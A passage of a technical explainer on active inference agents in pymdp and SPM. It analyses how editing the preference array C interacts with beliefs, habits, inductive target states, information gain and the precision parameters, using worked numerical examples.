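| Pragmatic value | `compute_expected_utility` | Predicted observations, C, the planning step |
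| Information gain about A | `calc_negative_pA_info_gain` | Learning counts for A, predicted states and observations |
| Information gain about B | `calc_negative_pB_info_gain` | Learning counts for B, earlier and predicted states, the action |
| Choose an action | `sample_action` | Policy posterior |
| Learn A and B | `infer_parameters` | Beliefs, observations, actions, learning rates |

C appears in one row. The function that computes the full score also takes C as an input, but only the pragmatic value term uses it. In the other form of the score, C affects risk but not ambiguity.

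`infer_states` and `infer_parameters` are methods of the agent, which contains C, so they could read C without listing it as an input. The source code rules this out for state inference. In version 0.0.7.1 of pymdp, which already included the JAX code, `update_posterior_states` updates the beliefs using A, B, the observations, the past actions and the prior, and receives neither C nor the policy posterior. For learning, the pymdp entry for `infer_parameters` describes the result as an agent with updated A and B arrays and updated counts for each, and doesn't mention any use of preferences.

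In the gambling machine example, the same edit as before changes some quantities but not others. The last two rows assume a policy precision of 1 and a flat habit prior.

| Quantity | Win = 1 | Win = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the context is good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same belief after playing and winning | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Predicted probability of winning, if the agent plays | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Information gain from playing, in nats | 0.193 | 0.193 |
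| Information gain from the hint, in nats | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Pragmatic value of playing, in nats (C as typed) | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of choosing to play | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Probability of choosing the hint | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The second row matters because unchanged present beliefs don't guarantee that the agent will interpret new evidence the same way. The edit leaves that interpretation unchanged too, so an agent that badly wants to win draws the same conclusion from a win as one that hardly cares.

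A user can confirm this in a few lines, using `agent` for the original and `edited` for the copy with the new C:

```python
qs_old = agent.infer_states(obs, empirical_prior=prior)
qs_new = edited.infer_states(obs, empirical_prior=prior)
all(jnp.allclose(a, b) for a, b in zip(qs_old, qs_new))    # True
```

The scoring functions also have a switch, `use_utility`, that removes the pragmatic term. With the switch off, editing C should not affect the policy posterior. If the posterior still changes, the user has altered something else along with C.

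At the moment of the edit, A, B, D, E, the current state beliefs and each policy's information gain stay the same. Afterwards, the agent may act differently and so observe different things, which can change its beliefs.

### Beliefs averaged over policies in SPM

This view needs a qualification for SPM, because its agents hold beliefs at two levels. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that holds separate beliefs about past and future states for each policy. The agent then averages these beliefs, weighting each policy by its posterior probability, and uses the averaged predictions to guide its next action.

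An edit to C leaves the separate records alone. Smith, Friston and Whyte, in *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, calculate the beliefs about each time step τ by combining messages from the step before, the step after and the current observation:

ln q(sτ | π) = ½ ln( B sτ₋₁ ) + ½ ln( B† sτ₊₁ ) + ln p(oτ | sτ) + constant

Here B† is the transposed transition matrix, which carries information backwards in time. At the first step, D replaces the message from the past. The formula does not include preferences, and the example script that demonstrates it never defines a C. The pymdp developers wrote MATLAB test scripts that outline the message passing in `spm_MDP_VB_X.m`. These scripts fill a C array with random numbers but do not pass it to the message-passing function.

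The edit does change beliefs averaged over policies, because it changes the weight each policy gets. One policy puts the agent at the machine in the next step, and the other puts it at the hint. With the probabilities from the table above, the averaged belief that the agent will be at the machine rises from 0.38 to 0.62, and the averaged prediction of a win rises from 0.19 to 0.31. The averaged belief that the context is good stays at 0.5, because that belief is the same under both policies.

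These are predictions about the agent's own behaviour, and they should change because the agent has become more likely to play. A user who compares averaged beliefs before and after an edit could mistake the shift for a change in what the agent believes about the machine. Comparing the beliefs separately for each policy avoids this mistake.

The case is harder when the agent isn't sure what it has just done. In one maze simulation by Friston and colleagues, an unexpected outcome on trial 12 left three policies with appreciable probability, including one that stayed in the lower arm and one that returned to the centre. When policies imply different present locations, the agent's averaged belief about where it is depends on the policies' weights, and so can depend on C.

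Suppose two such policies are equally probable, and an edit gives the lower-arm policy an advantage of 1 nat at a precision of 1. The averaged belief that the agent is in the lower arm rises from 0.50 to 0.73 without any new observation, which is literally wishful thinking. The effect disappears when observations show which arm the agent is in, because every policy that remains plausible then puts the agent in the same place.

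In SPM, the agent also uses the policy probabilities to weight each policy's transitions when it learns B, and it uses the scores to infer its policy precision. An edit can therefore affect both calculations without changing the beliefs held under any single policy.

### Habits can outweigh the new preferences

An edit to C can leave beliefs alone and still fail to change what the agent pursues, because the habit prior E also steers behaviour. Wilson and colleagues list beliefs, preferences, predictions and policies among the components that an observer can inspect, but they don't list habits, so E has no clear place in their account.

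If the agent at the machine has a habit of reading the hint, encoded in E as a prior probability of 0.8 for that policy, the habit adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 to the hint's advantage over playing. The edit moves playing from 0.5 behind to 0.5 ahead, but at a precision of 1 that lead is too small to overcome the habit.

| Habit prior for the hint | Policy precision γ | P(hint), win = 1 | P(hint), win = 3 |
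|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.9999 | 0.0013 |

In the middle row, the edit changed the agent's probabilities, but an agent that always takes its most probable action would read the hint both before and after the edit. Playing would become the more probable choice only if the entry for a win exceeded 4.77. In the last row, the same habit has little effect because γ multiplies the score but not ln E. The scripts by Smith and colleagues start from a precision of 1, whereas pymdp's scoring functions default to 16. A habit that keeps an edit from changing the agent's choice in one package may therefore have no visible effect in the other.

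Habits also make it harder to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent in the middle row reads the hint with probability 0.71 after the edit. From this, an observer who assumed it had no habits would estimate its log-preference for a win at about 0.23, when the true value is 3.

The problem is general because, according to a theorem Friston and colleagues cite, any behaviour is approximately optimal under some set of preferences. They regard this as an advantage, since it lets researchers describe any person or animal by its prior preferences. It also means that someone checking an edit can't distinguish preferences from habits by behaviour alone. Wilson and colleagues' claim that actions are traceable is strongest where the observer can read the arrays, and weaker for systems built in other ways, which they also hope to assess.

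#### The devaluation simulation

Psychologists have a standard test for telling goal-directed behaviour from habit. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* describes the animal version. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then let it eat its fill so that the food loses its value. If the animal keeps pressing, they conclude that a habit controls its behaviour. The equivalent for a simulated agent is to edit its preferences after training, as Friston and colleagues did in their 2016 paper.

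The maze was the same as in the rat simulation described earlier, and the agent chose among eleven policies. Ten were fixed sequences of two moves, such as going to the cue and then to the left arm. The eleventh was a habit, which predicts the next state from the current one regardless of the time step. The agent learned it by observing its own behaviour, and each use of the habit also raised its prior probability. (Readers who open the paper should note that it calls the preferences U and uses C for the transitions of the habit.)

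In the basic setup, the log-preference was 3 for a reward, −3 for a missing reward and 0 for everything else. The simulation ran for 64 trials with the reward always on the same side. At trial 48, when the habit was well established, Friston and colleagues switched the preferences to favor the neutral outcome. The agent kept behaving as before, and the habit grew stronger with each repetition.

They then repeated the simulation but switched the preferences after 16 trials, before the habit had fully formed. This time the agent changed its behaviour immediately and later acquired a habit that suited its new preferences.

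The early switch is good evidence that an edit changes only the agent's goals. The agent changed course before it encountered the devalued outcome again, so it did not have to learn from experience that the reward had lost its value. It combined its existing knowledge of the maze with the new preferences, as expected from the trace through the code.

The view stops being useful with the late switch, where the preferences changed just as much but the agent kept pursuing the old reward. Friston and colleagues explain that the habit had come to predict the agent's experience better than the equivalent fixed sequence did. The F term in the policy posterior measures this fit to past observations, and neither this term nor the habit's prior probability depends on current preferences.

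The simulation shows that an established habit can resist an edit, but not how common this is. Friston and colleagues report a single run for each timing and don't vary the size of the change in preferences, so a larger change might have broken the habit. Unlike a plain E array, their habit also has its own transition probabilities. In the simplified script by Smith and colleagues, habits are a list with one number per policy. Such a list can still preserve old goals if the agent built it by counting its past choices, because editing C does not reset the counts.

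### Target states in inductive planning

pymdp has another place for goals, which comes into use when an agent plans inductively. In this method, the user marks the hidden states that the agent should reach, and the software works backwards through B to find which states can lead there and in how many steps. The marks go into an array called H, with 1 for a target and 0 for anything else. pymdp's `generate_I_matrix` turns H and B into a set of reachability matrices, I, and the score gains an extra term that favours progress towards the target. C plays no part in this term.

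The grid-world notebook in the pymdp repository shows that the two kinds of goal can be set separately. The agent starts in the middle of a seven-by-seven grid, at (3, 3), and should reach the corner at (6, 6). The notebook enters this goal twice, as a preferred observation in C and as a target state in H. It turns off both kinds of information gain and limits the agent's planning to one step, while the inductive calculation works back seven steps from the target. The agent reaches the corner in six moves.

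Suppose a user edits C so that the agent prefers the opposite corner, (0, 0), but leaves H unchanged. No single move from the middle of the grid reaches either corner, so all moves have equal pragmatic value under either C. Only the inductive term distinguishes between the moves, and it still favours (6, 6). The agent would set off for the old corner as before, and the user would see no error message explaining why.

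The current documentation for pymdp also passes C and H to the agent as separate arguments. It fills C from a variable named `desired_state_id`. If the user fills H from the same variable, the two goals agree when the agent is created, but nothing keeps them in agreement afterward. Replacing H in a finished agent may not be enough, because the inductive scoring function reads I. The safe procedure is to change C and H together, call `generate_I_matrix` again, and put the new I into the agent.

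## The view that an edit changes a trade-off between reward and information

An agent with no habits and no target states adds each policy's pragmatic value, which depends on C, to its information gain, both in nats, and favours the policy with the larger sum. On a second view of the edit, C therefore sets how curious the agent is as well as what it pursues. A programmer who makes an outcome more attractive also changes how much of it the agent will give up to learn something. On this view, the edit changes the agent's behaviour but leaves its beliefs alone.

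### Changing one entry of C

At the gambling machine, let the preference for a win be *w* and keep the other entries at 0 for "nothing" and −1 for a loss. The agent starts from even odds, so playing has a pragmatic value of ½*w* − ½. The information terms stay at 0.193 for playing and 0.693 for the hint, and the lead of playing over the hint is

½w − ½ + 0.193 − 0.693 = ½w − 1.00

Playing overtakes the hint when *w* passes about 2.00.

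| Win preference | Lead of playing, in nats | Probability of playing (γ = 1) | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500 | 0.38 | Hint |
| 1.9 | −0.050 | 0.49 | Hint |
| 2.1 | 0.050 | 0.51 | Play |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.62 | Play |
| 10 | 4.000 | 0.98 | Play |

A deterministic agent, which always takes its most probable action, behaves the same at 1 as at 1.9, and the same at 3 as at 10, but it reverses its choice between 1.9 and 2.1. An agent that samples its actions at random responds to all of these edits, but its probability of playing rises by only about 0.02 between 1.9 and 2.1, which an observer would need thousands of trials to detect.

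The other payout entries also have flip points. The change needed to reach one is the gap between the two policies divided by the difference in the outcome's probability under them. A loss, like a win, has probability 0.5 under playing and 0 under the hint, so its entry must rise by 1.00, from −1 to 0. The outcome "nothing" has probability 0 under playing and 1 under the hint, so its entry needs to fall by only 0.50.

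Some edits change the goal but not the trade-off between reward and information. If the programmer swaps the entries for a win and a loss, playing still has a pragmatic value of 0 at even odds, and the hint still leads by 0.500. The agent reads the hint as before, but then plays in the bad context and stays away in the good one. Raising the stakes symmetrically, to 3 for a win and −3 for a loss, doesn't affect the first choice either. An edit changes the trade-off only if it changes the difference in pragmatic value between policies that yield different amounts of information.

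The flip point also depends on what the agent already believes.

| Belief that the context is good | Information gain, hint | Information gain, playing | Win preference at which playing overtakes the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 (after one win) | 0.500 | 0.126 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 (after one loss) | 0.500 | 0.126 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

With *w* = 3, the agent plays first and keeps playing if it wins. If it loses, its belief in the good context falls to 0.2, the flip point rises above 3, and the agent takes the hint, which now leads by 0.094. The edit therefore delays the hint and makes it conditional on a loss. With *w* above 4, the agent would play the machine even if it were certain that the context was bad.

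### The edit in pymdp's bandit notebook

Heins makes such an edit in the bandit tutorial, with the stated aim of examining the tension between exploration and exploitation. The agent can play the left arm, play the right arm, take a hint or return to the start. It believes that the better arm gives a reward 80% of the time, that the other arm does so 20% of the time, and that the hint is right 70% of the time. In the first run, a reward has a log-preference of 2 and a loss has one of −4. The agent takes the hint twice, then plays the right arm for the remaining eight steps. Heins then raises the entry for a loss to 0 and builds a new agent from the changed arrays. This agent never takes the hint. It plays the left arm first, loses, and then plays the right arm nine times.

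Heins runs each setting once and also changes the environment between the runs, making the hint right 80% of the time instead of always and raising the better arm's payout rate from 70% to 80%. The first actions are still comparable, because the agent chooses its first action from its own model before the environment has returned anything. The arithmetic matches both runs.

| In nats, at the first step | Loss = −4 | Loss = 0 |
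|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic value of playing an arm | −1 | 1 |
| Information gain from playing an arm | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Total for playing an arm | −0.807 | 1.193 |
| Total for the hint (information only) | 0.082 | 0.082 |

The flip point for the loss entry is −2.22. In the first run, one hint raises the belief in the right arm to 0.7, and a second hint is still worth more than playing (0.069 against −0.116). After two hints that agree, playing is worth more (0.346 against 0.044), and the agent in the notebook starts to play.

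In the table, playing an arm gives this agent more than twice as much information as the hint does, because the hint is only 70% reliable. The first agent takes the hint because it is safe, and the edit makes the second agent play an arm, which is more informative. Heins correctly notes in a code comment that an agent should be more willing to explore both arms when a loss is less aversive. Stronger preferences do not always reduce exploration, but a strong aversion can stop an agent from learning by trial, and weakening it can make the agent explore again.

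Something similar happens in pymdp's *T-Maze Demo*, where cheese has a preference of 2, a shock has −3, and the user sets the cue and both arms to be fully reliable. A single visit to the cue or either arm reveals where the cheese is, so each provides 0.693 nats of information. The cue's advantage comes from C, because visiting an arm without first seeing the cue has a pragmatic value of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5, while visiting the cue has a pragmatic value of 0. If the user raised the preference for cheese to 3, a single visit to either would have the same total value.

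### The upper limit on information gain

Preferences have no upper limit, but information gain about hidden states does. The symmetry of mutual information, used earlier to connect the two forms of the score, also gives

information gain = H[ q(s | π) ] − Σ q(o | π) H[ q(s | o, π) ]

This is the agent's uncertainty about the state before the observation, minus the average uncertainty that would remain after it. Entropy is never negative for a finite list of states, so the second term can only reduce the total. Entropy over *n* states is largest when all are equally likely, where it equals ln *n*. Therefore

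information gain ≤ H[ q(s | π) ] ≤ ln n

Suppose policy 1 has a higher pragmatic value than policy 2, by an amount Δ. In the worst case for policy 1, it teaches the agent nothing and policy 2 resolves all uncertainty. The difference in their one-step scores is then

Δ + gain₁ − gain₂ ≥ Δ − H[ q(s | π₂) ] ≥ Δ − ln n

If Δ is larger than ln *n*, policy 1 scores higher for any A array. This holds when the habit prior is flat and there is no reward for learning the model's parameters.

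At the machine, the agent knows where each action will put it, so only the context is uncertain and the information gain is at most ln 2, or 0.693. Playing must score higher once ½*w* − ½ exceeds this limit, at a win preference of 2.39. The agent actually switches at a lower preference because playing also provides information. In Heins's notebook, the pragmatic gap between the hint and an arm is 1 nat in favour of the hint before the edit and 1 nat in favour of the arm after it. Both gaps exceed 0.693, so no change to the reliability of the hint or the arms could have altered either choice, as long as the agent still expected to win half the time. Information mattered in the first run only because it made the hint better than waiting at the start.

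The limit grows slowly with the size of the model. A grid of 49 squares allows at most 3.89 nats, and ten independent yes-or-no factors allow 6.93. A user who enters preferences of 50 or 100, as one might with rewards in reinforcement learning, can easily leave the agent with no effective curiosity. But the effect depends on the gap in *average* preference. If a policy makes an outcome with a preference of 50 only 1% likely, that outcome adds just 0.5 to the policy's average, which information can still outweigh.

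For longer policies, the default planners in both packages add up the information gain of each step, computed from predicted beliefs that are not updated on imagined observations. A two-step policy that reads the hint twice therefore gets an information gain of 0.693 for each reading, although the agent would learn nothing from the second. The total for a policy of *T* steps can be at most *T* ln *n*, and an edit may not have the same effect with longer policies as with short ones.

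### Flattening C

The opposite edit is to set every entry of C to the same value. The agent still chooses between policies, but only by their information gain, because pragmatic value is then the same for all of them.

At the machine, the flattened agent gives playing and the hint the same scores as the original agent did with a win at 1, because those preferences cancelled at even odds. An observer therefore couldn't detect the edit from the first move. The agents diverge only after the reading, which the original agent uses to decide whether to play. The flattened agent then has nothing left to learn about the context, so all its options score zero and its next action depends on its habits or on how the software breaks ties.

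An agent with flattened preferences seeks information rather than randomness. If a second machine paid out half the time in either context, its outcomes would be as unpredictable as possible, with an entropy of 0.693. Its ambiguity would also be 0.693, because knowing the context wouldn't help to predict the payout. The expected information gain is the entropy minus the ambiguity, which here is zero, so the agent would have no reason to play this machine.

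An agent needs a preference for being idle in order to stay idle. If the model included a "resting" action with its own observation, a log-preference above 0.693 for that observation would outweigh anything the flattened agent could learn about the context in one step. With a lower log-preference, the agent might still read hints.

An agent can also lose its incentive to gain information. According to *Active inference and the two-step task*, which compares active inference with other models of human choice, such an agent can behave much like a reinforcement learner that only maximises reward, especially on simple tasks. In pymdp, a user can set switches to make an agent seek only reward or only information, without editing C.

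### Information about the model's parameters

The limit of ln *n* applies to uncertainty about the current state. An agent may also be unsure of the A array, for example about how often a machine pays in a given context. It then keeps counts of the outcomes it has seen in each state, and the score can include a bonus, often called novelty, for policies that would improve those counts.

In SPM, enabling learning also enables the bonus. The simplified script by Smith and colleagues computes it whenever the model contains the lower-case field `a`, which holds the counts. In pymdp, the bonus is off by default, and the user has to supply counts and set `use_param_info_gain` to true to turn it on. Two agents with the same C and learning rule can therefore explore differently in the two packages.

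A separate teaching script by Smith and colleagues shows how the bonus fades. It uses two states and two outcomes, with the agent 90% sure of the first state, and multiplies all the counts by ten and then by a hundred. The outcome probabilities stay the same, and the agent only becomes more confident in them. The bonus comes to 0.505, 0.051 and 0.005 nats. When the agent is certain of the state, the script's formula reduces to

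novelty = (K − 1) / 2N

where *K* is the number of possible outcomes and *N* the total count for that state. With two outcomes and a total count of 1, the bonus is 0.5, as large as the hint's original lead over playing. With a count of 50, it is 0.01.

The effect of an edit therefore depends on when it is made. Suppose an edit gives a familiar option an advantage of 0.1 nats in pragmatic value over an unfamiliar one with two outcomes, and the options are otherwise equal. The agent still prefers the unfamiliar option until its count reaches 5, then switches. If the same edit were made late in training, it would take effect at once. The formula is an approximation that grows without limit as the count approaches zero, so very small starting counts can outweigh preferences that the user thought were strong.

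Smith and colleagues revised their scripts in August 2024 so that a higher forgetting rate makes counts decay faster, but never below their starting values. In this version, forgetting can restore the bonus, but not beyond its initial size.

Information about states doesn't fade in this way if the world keeps changing. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* describes an agent choosing between a safe option and a risky one that pays a high reward 75% or 25% of the time, depending on the context. A cue reveals the context, which changes at random from trial to trial, so the agent starts each trial uncertain and the cue is worth sampling again. Over 32 trials, the agent always sampled the cue first and took the risky option only when the cue indicated the better context.

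Preferences can also stop the agent from learning parts of its model. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, which describes a Julia package, includes a simulation of an agent facing two arms whose payout rates it could learn only from experience. The agent read a cue, went to the left arm and stayed with it. Its estimate for that arm reached 0.94, against a true value of 0.95, but it learned nothing about the right arm because it never went there. The paper attributes this partly to C and suggests that flatter preferences, or lower values of γ and α, would make this outcome less likely, but it doesn't report a run with a flatter C for comparison.

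### The explore-exploit task of Smith and colleagues

The task in Heins's notebook comes from the 2022 tutorial by Smith, Friston and Whyte, which uses it as a simple example of how to build an active inference model and fit it to behaviour. A trial has three time steps, so the agent can make two moves. Two parameters set the payout preferences. *la* stands for loss aversion, and *rs* stands for risk-seeking and determines how much the agent values a win.

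| Payout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | 0 | −*la* | −*la* |
| Win | 0 | *rs* | *rs*/2 |

Halving the value of a win at the third step penalizes taking the hint. When Smith and colleagues fit the model to a person's choices, their routine starts from *la* = 1 and *rs* = 5. It gives the logarithm of each parameter a prior variance of ¼, so one standard deviation either side of the starting value of *rs* runs from about 3.0 to 8.2.

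The scoring rule shows where in this range the agent should stop taking the hint. Suppose that the hint is always right, that the better arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that the agent has four plans: take the hint and then play left or right, or play left or right immediately and then return to the start. The default planner gives these totals:

play at once: ½rs − ½la + 0.193

hint first: 0.693 + ¼rs − ½la + 0.193

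The difference is ¼*rs* − 0.693, so a plan that plays at once scores higher than a plan that starts with the hint when *rs* is above 2.77. Without the halving, the plan that starts with the hint would score 0.693 higher for any value of *rs*, and no edit to the preference for winning could make the agent skip the hint.

The agent may still take the hint when *rs* is well above 2.77. Two of the four plans begin with the hint, and one begins with each arm. If the agent adds up the probabilities of all plans with the same first action, the hint gets the probability of two plans and each arm gets the probability of one. At a precision of 1, the hint remains the most probable first action until *rs* reaches 5.55. At the starting value of 5, the agent takes the hint with a probability of 0.36 and plays each arm with a probability of 0.32. It is more likely to play one of the arms than to take the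 hint, but a deterministic version would always take the hint because that is the most probable single action.

The loss aversion parameter cancels out of the comparison, which seems wrong because a hint should be more useful to someone who hates losing. It cancels because each plan in the default planner is a fixed sequence. The planner scores the second move as if the agent would play the same arm whatever the hint showed, so the predicted chance of losing is one half with or without the hint.

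Sophisticated inference, the tree search mentioned earlier, accounts for what the agent would do after each reading. Playing the indicated arm then wins 80% of the time, and the hint is worth 0.693 + 0.4*rs* − 0.2*la*. The agent gambles immediately only if *rs* exceeds about 5.00 + 3*la*. The flip point is 8.00 with *la* = 1 and 11.00 with *la* = 2.

The same edit to *la* thus has no effect on the choice between hint and gamble under one planner and a large effect under the other. The view that preferences and information compete therefore holds where the agent values information for its own sake. But a planner that also calculates how it would use the information can assign a hint more value when the stakes rise.

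### Whether the trade-off depends on the form of the score

All these flip points depend on a score with preferences over outcomes and a separate term for information gain. Champion and colleagues object that the forms of expected free energy are less interchangeable than papers often imply. The two forms that use preferred outcomes are equal, as shown earlier. The two that use preferred states are equal to each other but are only an upper bound on the first two. An agent that minimises this bound may rank policies differently from one that minimises either of the first two forms.

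The derivation that connects the pairs also requires that A could produce the preferred outcomes from some distribution over states, a condition that the machine's preferences did not meet. In Champion and colleagues' example of a failure, the two states produce the first outcome with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent prefers that outcome with probability 0.8. Solving for the preferred distribution over states gives 2 and −1, which cannot be probabilities.

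The same restriction applies to edits. At the machine, wins can outnumber losses by at most four to one, so the win and loss entries of a compatible C can differ by at most ln 4, or 1.39. With the loss entry at −1, the win entry can be at most 0.39. This agent plays first, instead of taking the hint, only when the win entry reaches 2.00, so a user can't get it to do so by raising that entry alone without breaking the restriction.

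The 2024 preprint by Champion and colleagues said that an agent could not have arbitrary preferences over outcomes. Users of SPM and pymdp don't have to respect this limit. The version published in *Neural Computation* in 2026 confines the problem to cases that need preferences over both outcomes and states, and accepts that standard implementations with either kind alone work coherently. pymdp adds information gain to a pragmatic value computed from preferences over outcomes. SPM also takes preferences over outcomes. The teaching scripts by Smith and colleagues and Heins's *Tutorial 1* both compute ambiguity and risk over outcomes.

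The objection matters to someone who moves a model to software with preferences over states. Champion and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds of score lead to different behaviour, but a small change to the machine example shows that they can. Add an action, "wait", that always produces the same observation and leaves the context alone, and let the agent prefer all states equally. Waiting and reading the hint then carry the same risk over states, since neither changes the odds on the context. Both have zero ambiguity, because knowing the context would tell the agent exactly what it would observe. The scores are therefore equal, and the agent has no reason to read a hint that would remove all its uncertainty. If the agent has flat preferences over outcomes instead, reading the hint scores 0.693 nats better than waiting.

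More recent work has sought a firmer basis for the trade-off. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result that minimising expected free energy can be recast as ordinary variational inference, which agents already use for perception, in a model with added "epistemic priors". The drive for information then comes from these priors, which the modeller adds explicitly alongside the preferences.

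## Whether stronger preferences and higher precision are the same thing

A flip point shows which policy scores higher after an edit, but how reliably the agent follows that policy also depends on the policy precision γ. Multiplying every entry of C by 16 may seem equivalent to multiplying γ by 16, because γ multiplies the whole score and C is part of that score. The two changes are identical in a simple reinforcement learning model that chooses by a softmax over expected rewards.

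Stronger preferences and higher precision have different effects in the gambling machine example. With the original preferences, raising the precision γ from 1 to 16 increases the probability of reading the hint from 0.62 to 0.9997. Multiplying the preference vector C by 16 leaves that probability at 0.62, because a win and a loss still cancel at even odds.

### Scaling C and scaling γ

Let *k* be the number that multiplies C. The log-odds of playing over reading the hint are then

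ln [ Q(play) / Q(hint) ] = ln [ E(play) / E(hint) ] + γ ( kΔU + ΔI )

where ΔU is the difference in pragmatic value before scaling and ΔI is the difference in information gain. Preferences therefore enter with a weight of γ*k* and information with a weight of γ. Changing *k* alters the balance between them, while changing γ makes both count for more against the habit prior.

With a win at 3 instead of 1, ΔU is 1 and ΔI is −0.50, so playing scores higher only if *k* exceeds about 0.50. A positive γ cannot reverse the order because it does not change the sign of the bracket. The table gives the probability of playing with a flat habit prior.

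| Preferences | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 | γ = 4 | γ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, −1) × 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| (0, 3, −1) × 1 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.9997 |
| (0, 3, −1) × 4 | 0.71 | 0.97 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 |

An agent's behavior depends on more than the product of *k* and γ. In the table, agents with a product of 1 play with probabilities of 0.27, 0.62 and 0.71.

Only the product of *k* and γ matters when ΔI is zero. In pymdp, a user can make ΔI zero by setting `use_states_info_gain` to false and leaving the bonus for learning parameters off. ΔI is also zero once the agent has nothing left to learn. For example, an agent with *k* = 2 and γ = 1 and an agent with *k* = 1 and γ = 2 both play with probability 0.988 after a reading of "good". Before the reading, the first plays with probability 0.82 and the second with 0.73.

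This equivalence holds even if the habit prior isn't flat, because ln E is outside the bracket and neither change affects it. Removing the ambiguity term is not enough to make the two changes equivalent, because the remaining risk term includes the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which does not grow with C.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports a foraging simulation that varied the precision γ, running an active inference agent for 300 episodes at each of several values. Precision strongly affected how random the agent's behaviour was and how long it survived, but staying at food sources dominated its behaviour at every value tested. At one precision, the agent lived about as long as a rival designed to occupy a wide range of states and actions, but it spent 41% of its time on a food source, compared with 26% for the rival.

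### How γ changes the effect of an edit

Raising the preference for a win from 1 to 3 moves playing from 0.50 nats behind taking the hint to 0.50 nats ahead, whatever the precision (γ). The precision determines how much this change affects behaviour.

| γ | P(play), win = 1 | P(play), win = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

An observer would hardly notice the edit at γ = 0.1, but at γ = 16 the agent would seem to have changed character completely. Precision has the same effect on small edits near the flip point. Moving the win preference from 1.9 to 2.1 raises the probability of playing by about 0.02 at γ = 1 and by 0.38 (from 0.31 to 0.69) at γ = 16.

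At the machine, where each action belongs to one policy and habits are flat, γ does not affect the choice of an agent that always takes its most probable action. With longer policies, γ can change the choice, because the agent adds up the probabilities of all policies that share a first action.

In the explore-exploit task from the previous section, changing the precision γ can change a deterministic agent's first action without changing its ranking of plans. Two plans begin with the hint and only one begins with each arm. At the starting value *rs* = 5, a plan that plays at once scores 0.557 nats better than a plan that takes the hint first, but the two hint plans are together more probable than it as long as 0.557γ is less than ln 2. The agent therefore takes the hint when γ is below about 1.24 and gambles when γ is above it.

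This agent stops taking the hint at *rs* = 2.77 + 2.77/γ, which is 5.55 at γ = 1 and 2.95 at γ = 16. A user who tests an edit at one precision and deploys the agent at another may therefore get a different first action.

### Habits and the action precision

Habits are the other reason that γ can change which policy is most probable. In the earlier example, a prior probability of 0.8 for reading the hint outweighed a win preference of 3 at γ = 1 but not at γ = 16. The habit favours reading the hint by 1.386 nats and the score favours playing by 0.50γ, so playing becomes more probable once γ exceeds about 2.8.

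The action precision α acts later. Once the agent has a probability for each action, it raises each probability to the power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With one policy per action, the log-odds become

α ln [ E(play) / E(hint) ] + αγ ( kΔU + ΔI )

So α multiplies both the habit and the score, while γ leaves the habit unscaled. For the agent with the hint habit, raising α and raising γ therefore have opposite effects.

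| γ | α | P(hint), habit 0.8, win = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 16 | >0.9999 |
| 16 | 16 | <0.0001 |

Raising γ lets the edited preferences override the habit, whereas raising α at γ = 1 makes the agent follow the habit almost always, because α only makes the action that was already more likely even more likely. The two parameters are therefore not interchangeable for a user who wants an edit to show more clearly in behaviour.

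With flat habits and one policy per action, α and γ affect choices only through their product, so you can't tell from an agent's choices whether it is confident about its policies or precise in carrying them out.

*Introducing ActiveInference.jl* mistakenly states in its definitions that higher values of α make action selection more random. It later states correctly that behaviour becomes essentially deterministic when α is very high.

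### Default values

In the current pymdp reference, α and γ both default to 16, but α has no effect when action selection is deterministic, which is the default. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* also uses 16 for both and calls the values standard. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) keeps γ at 16 throughout its simulations.

These function defaults apply when a user calls the functions directly and omits the arguments. An `Agent` object passes its own settings to the functions, so the values to check are `agent.gamma` and `agent.alpha` in the installed version. Setting both explicitly makes this check unnecessary and keeps a change of defaults between releases from being mistaken for an effect of the edit.

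Switching pymdp to stochastic selection adds little randomness when both parameters are 16. Their product is 256, so with flat habits and one policy per action, an action that leads by only 0.02 nats has a probability of 0.994. Setting α to 1 makes pymdp sample actions with the probabilities that the policy posterior gives them.

The fitting routine by Smith and colleagues starts α at 16 and β at 1, so γ also starts at 1. For a one-step choice with flat habits, the product of α and γ is then 16, one sixteenth of its value in pymdp with stochastic action selection. The same edit to C can therefore appear to sharpen choices much more in pymdp than in SPM.

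### How SPM infers its precision

In pymdp, the functions take γ as an input and don't return an updated value, so editing C cannot change γ. SPM can revise γ during a trial. Smith and colleagues isolate this calculation in a short script, so readers can follow what an edit does.

The script works with β, the inverse of γ, and starts from a prior value β₀. It first computes the policy probabilities without the latest evidence:

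π₀ = softmax( ln E − γG )

It then computes them again with F, the misfit between each policy and the observations:

π = softmax( ln E − γG − F )

Next it multiplies the change in each policy's probability by that policy's −G and adds up the results:

error = Σ ( π − π₀ )( −G )

The error is positive if the observations have moved probability towards policies with good scores. In that case β falls and γ rises:

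β ← β − ( β − β₀ + error ) / ψ,  γ = 1/β

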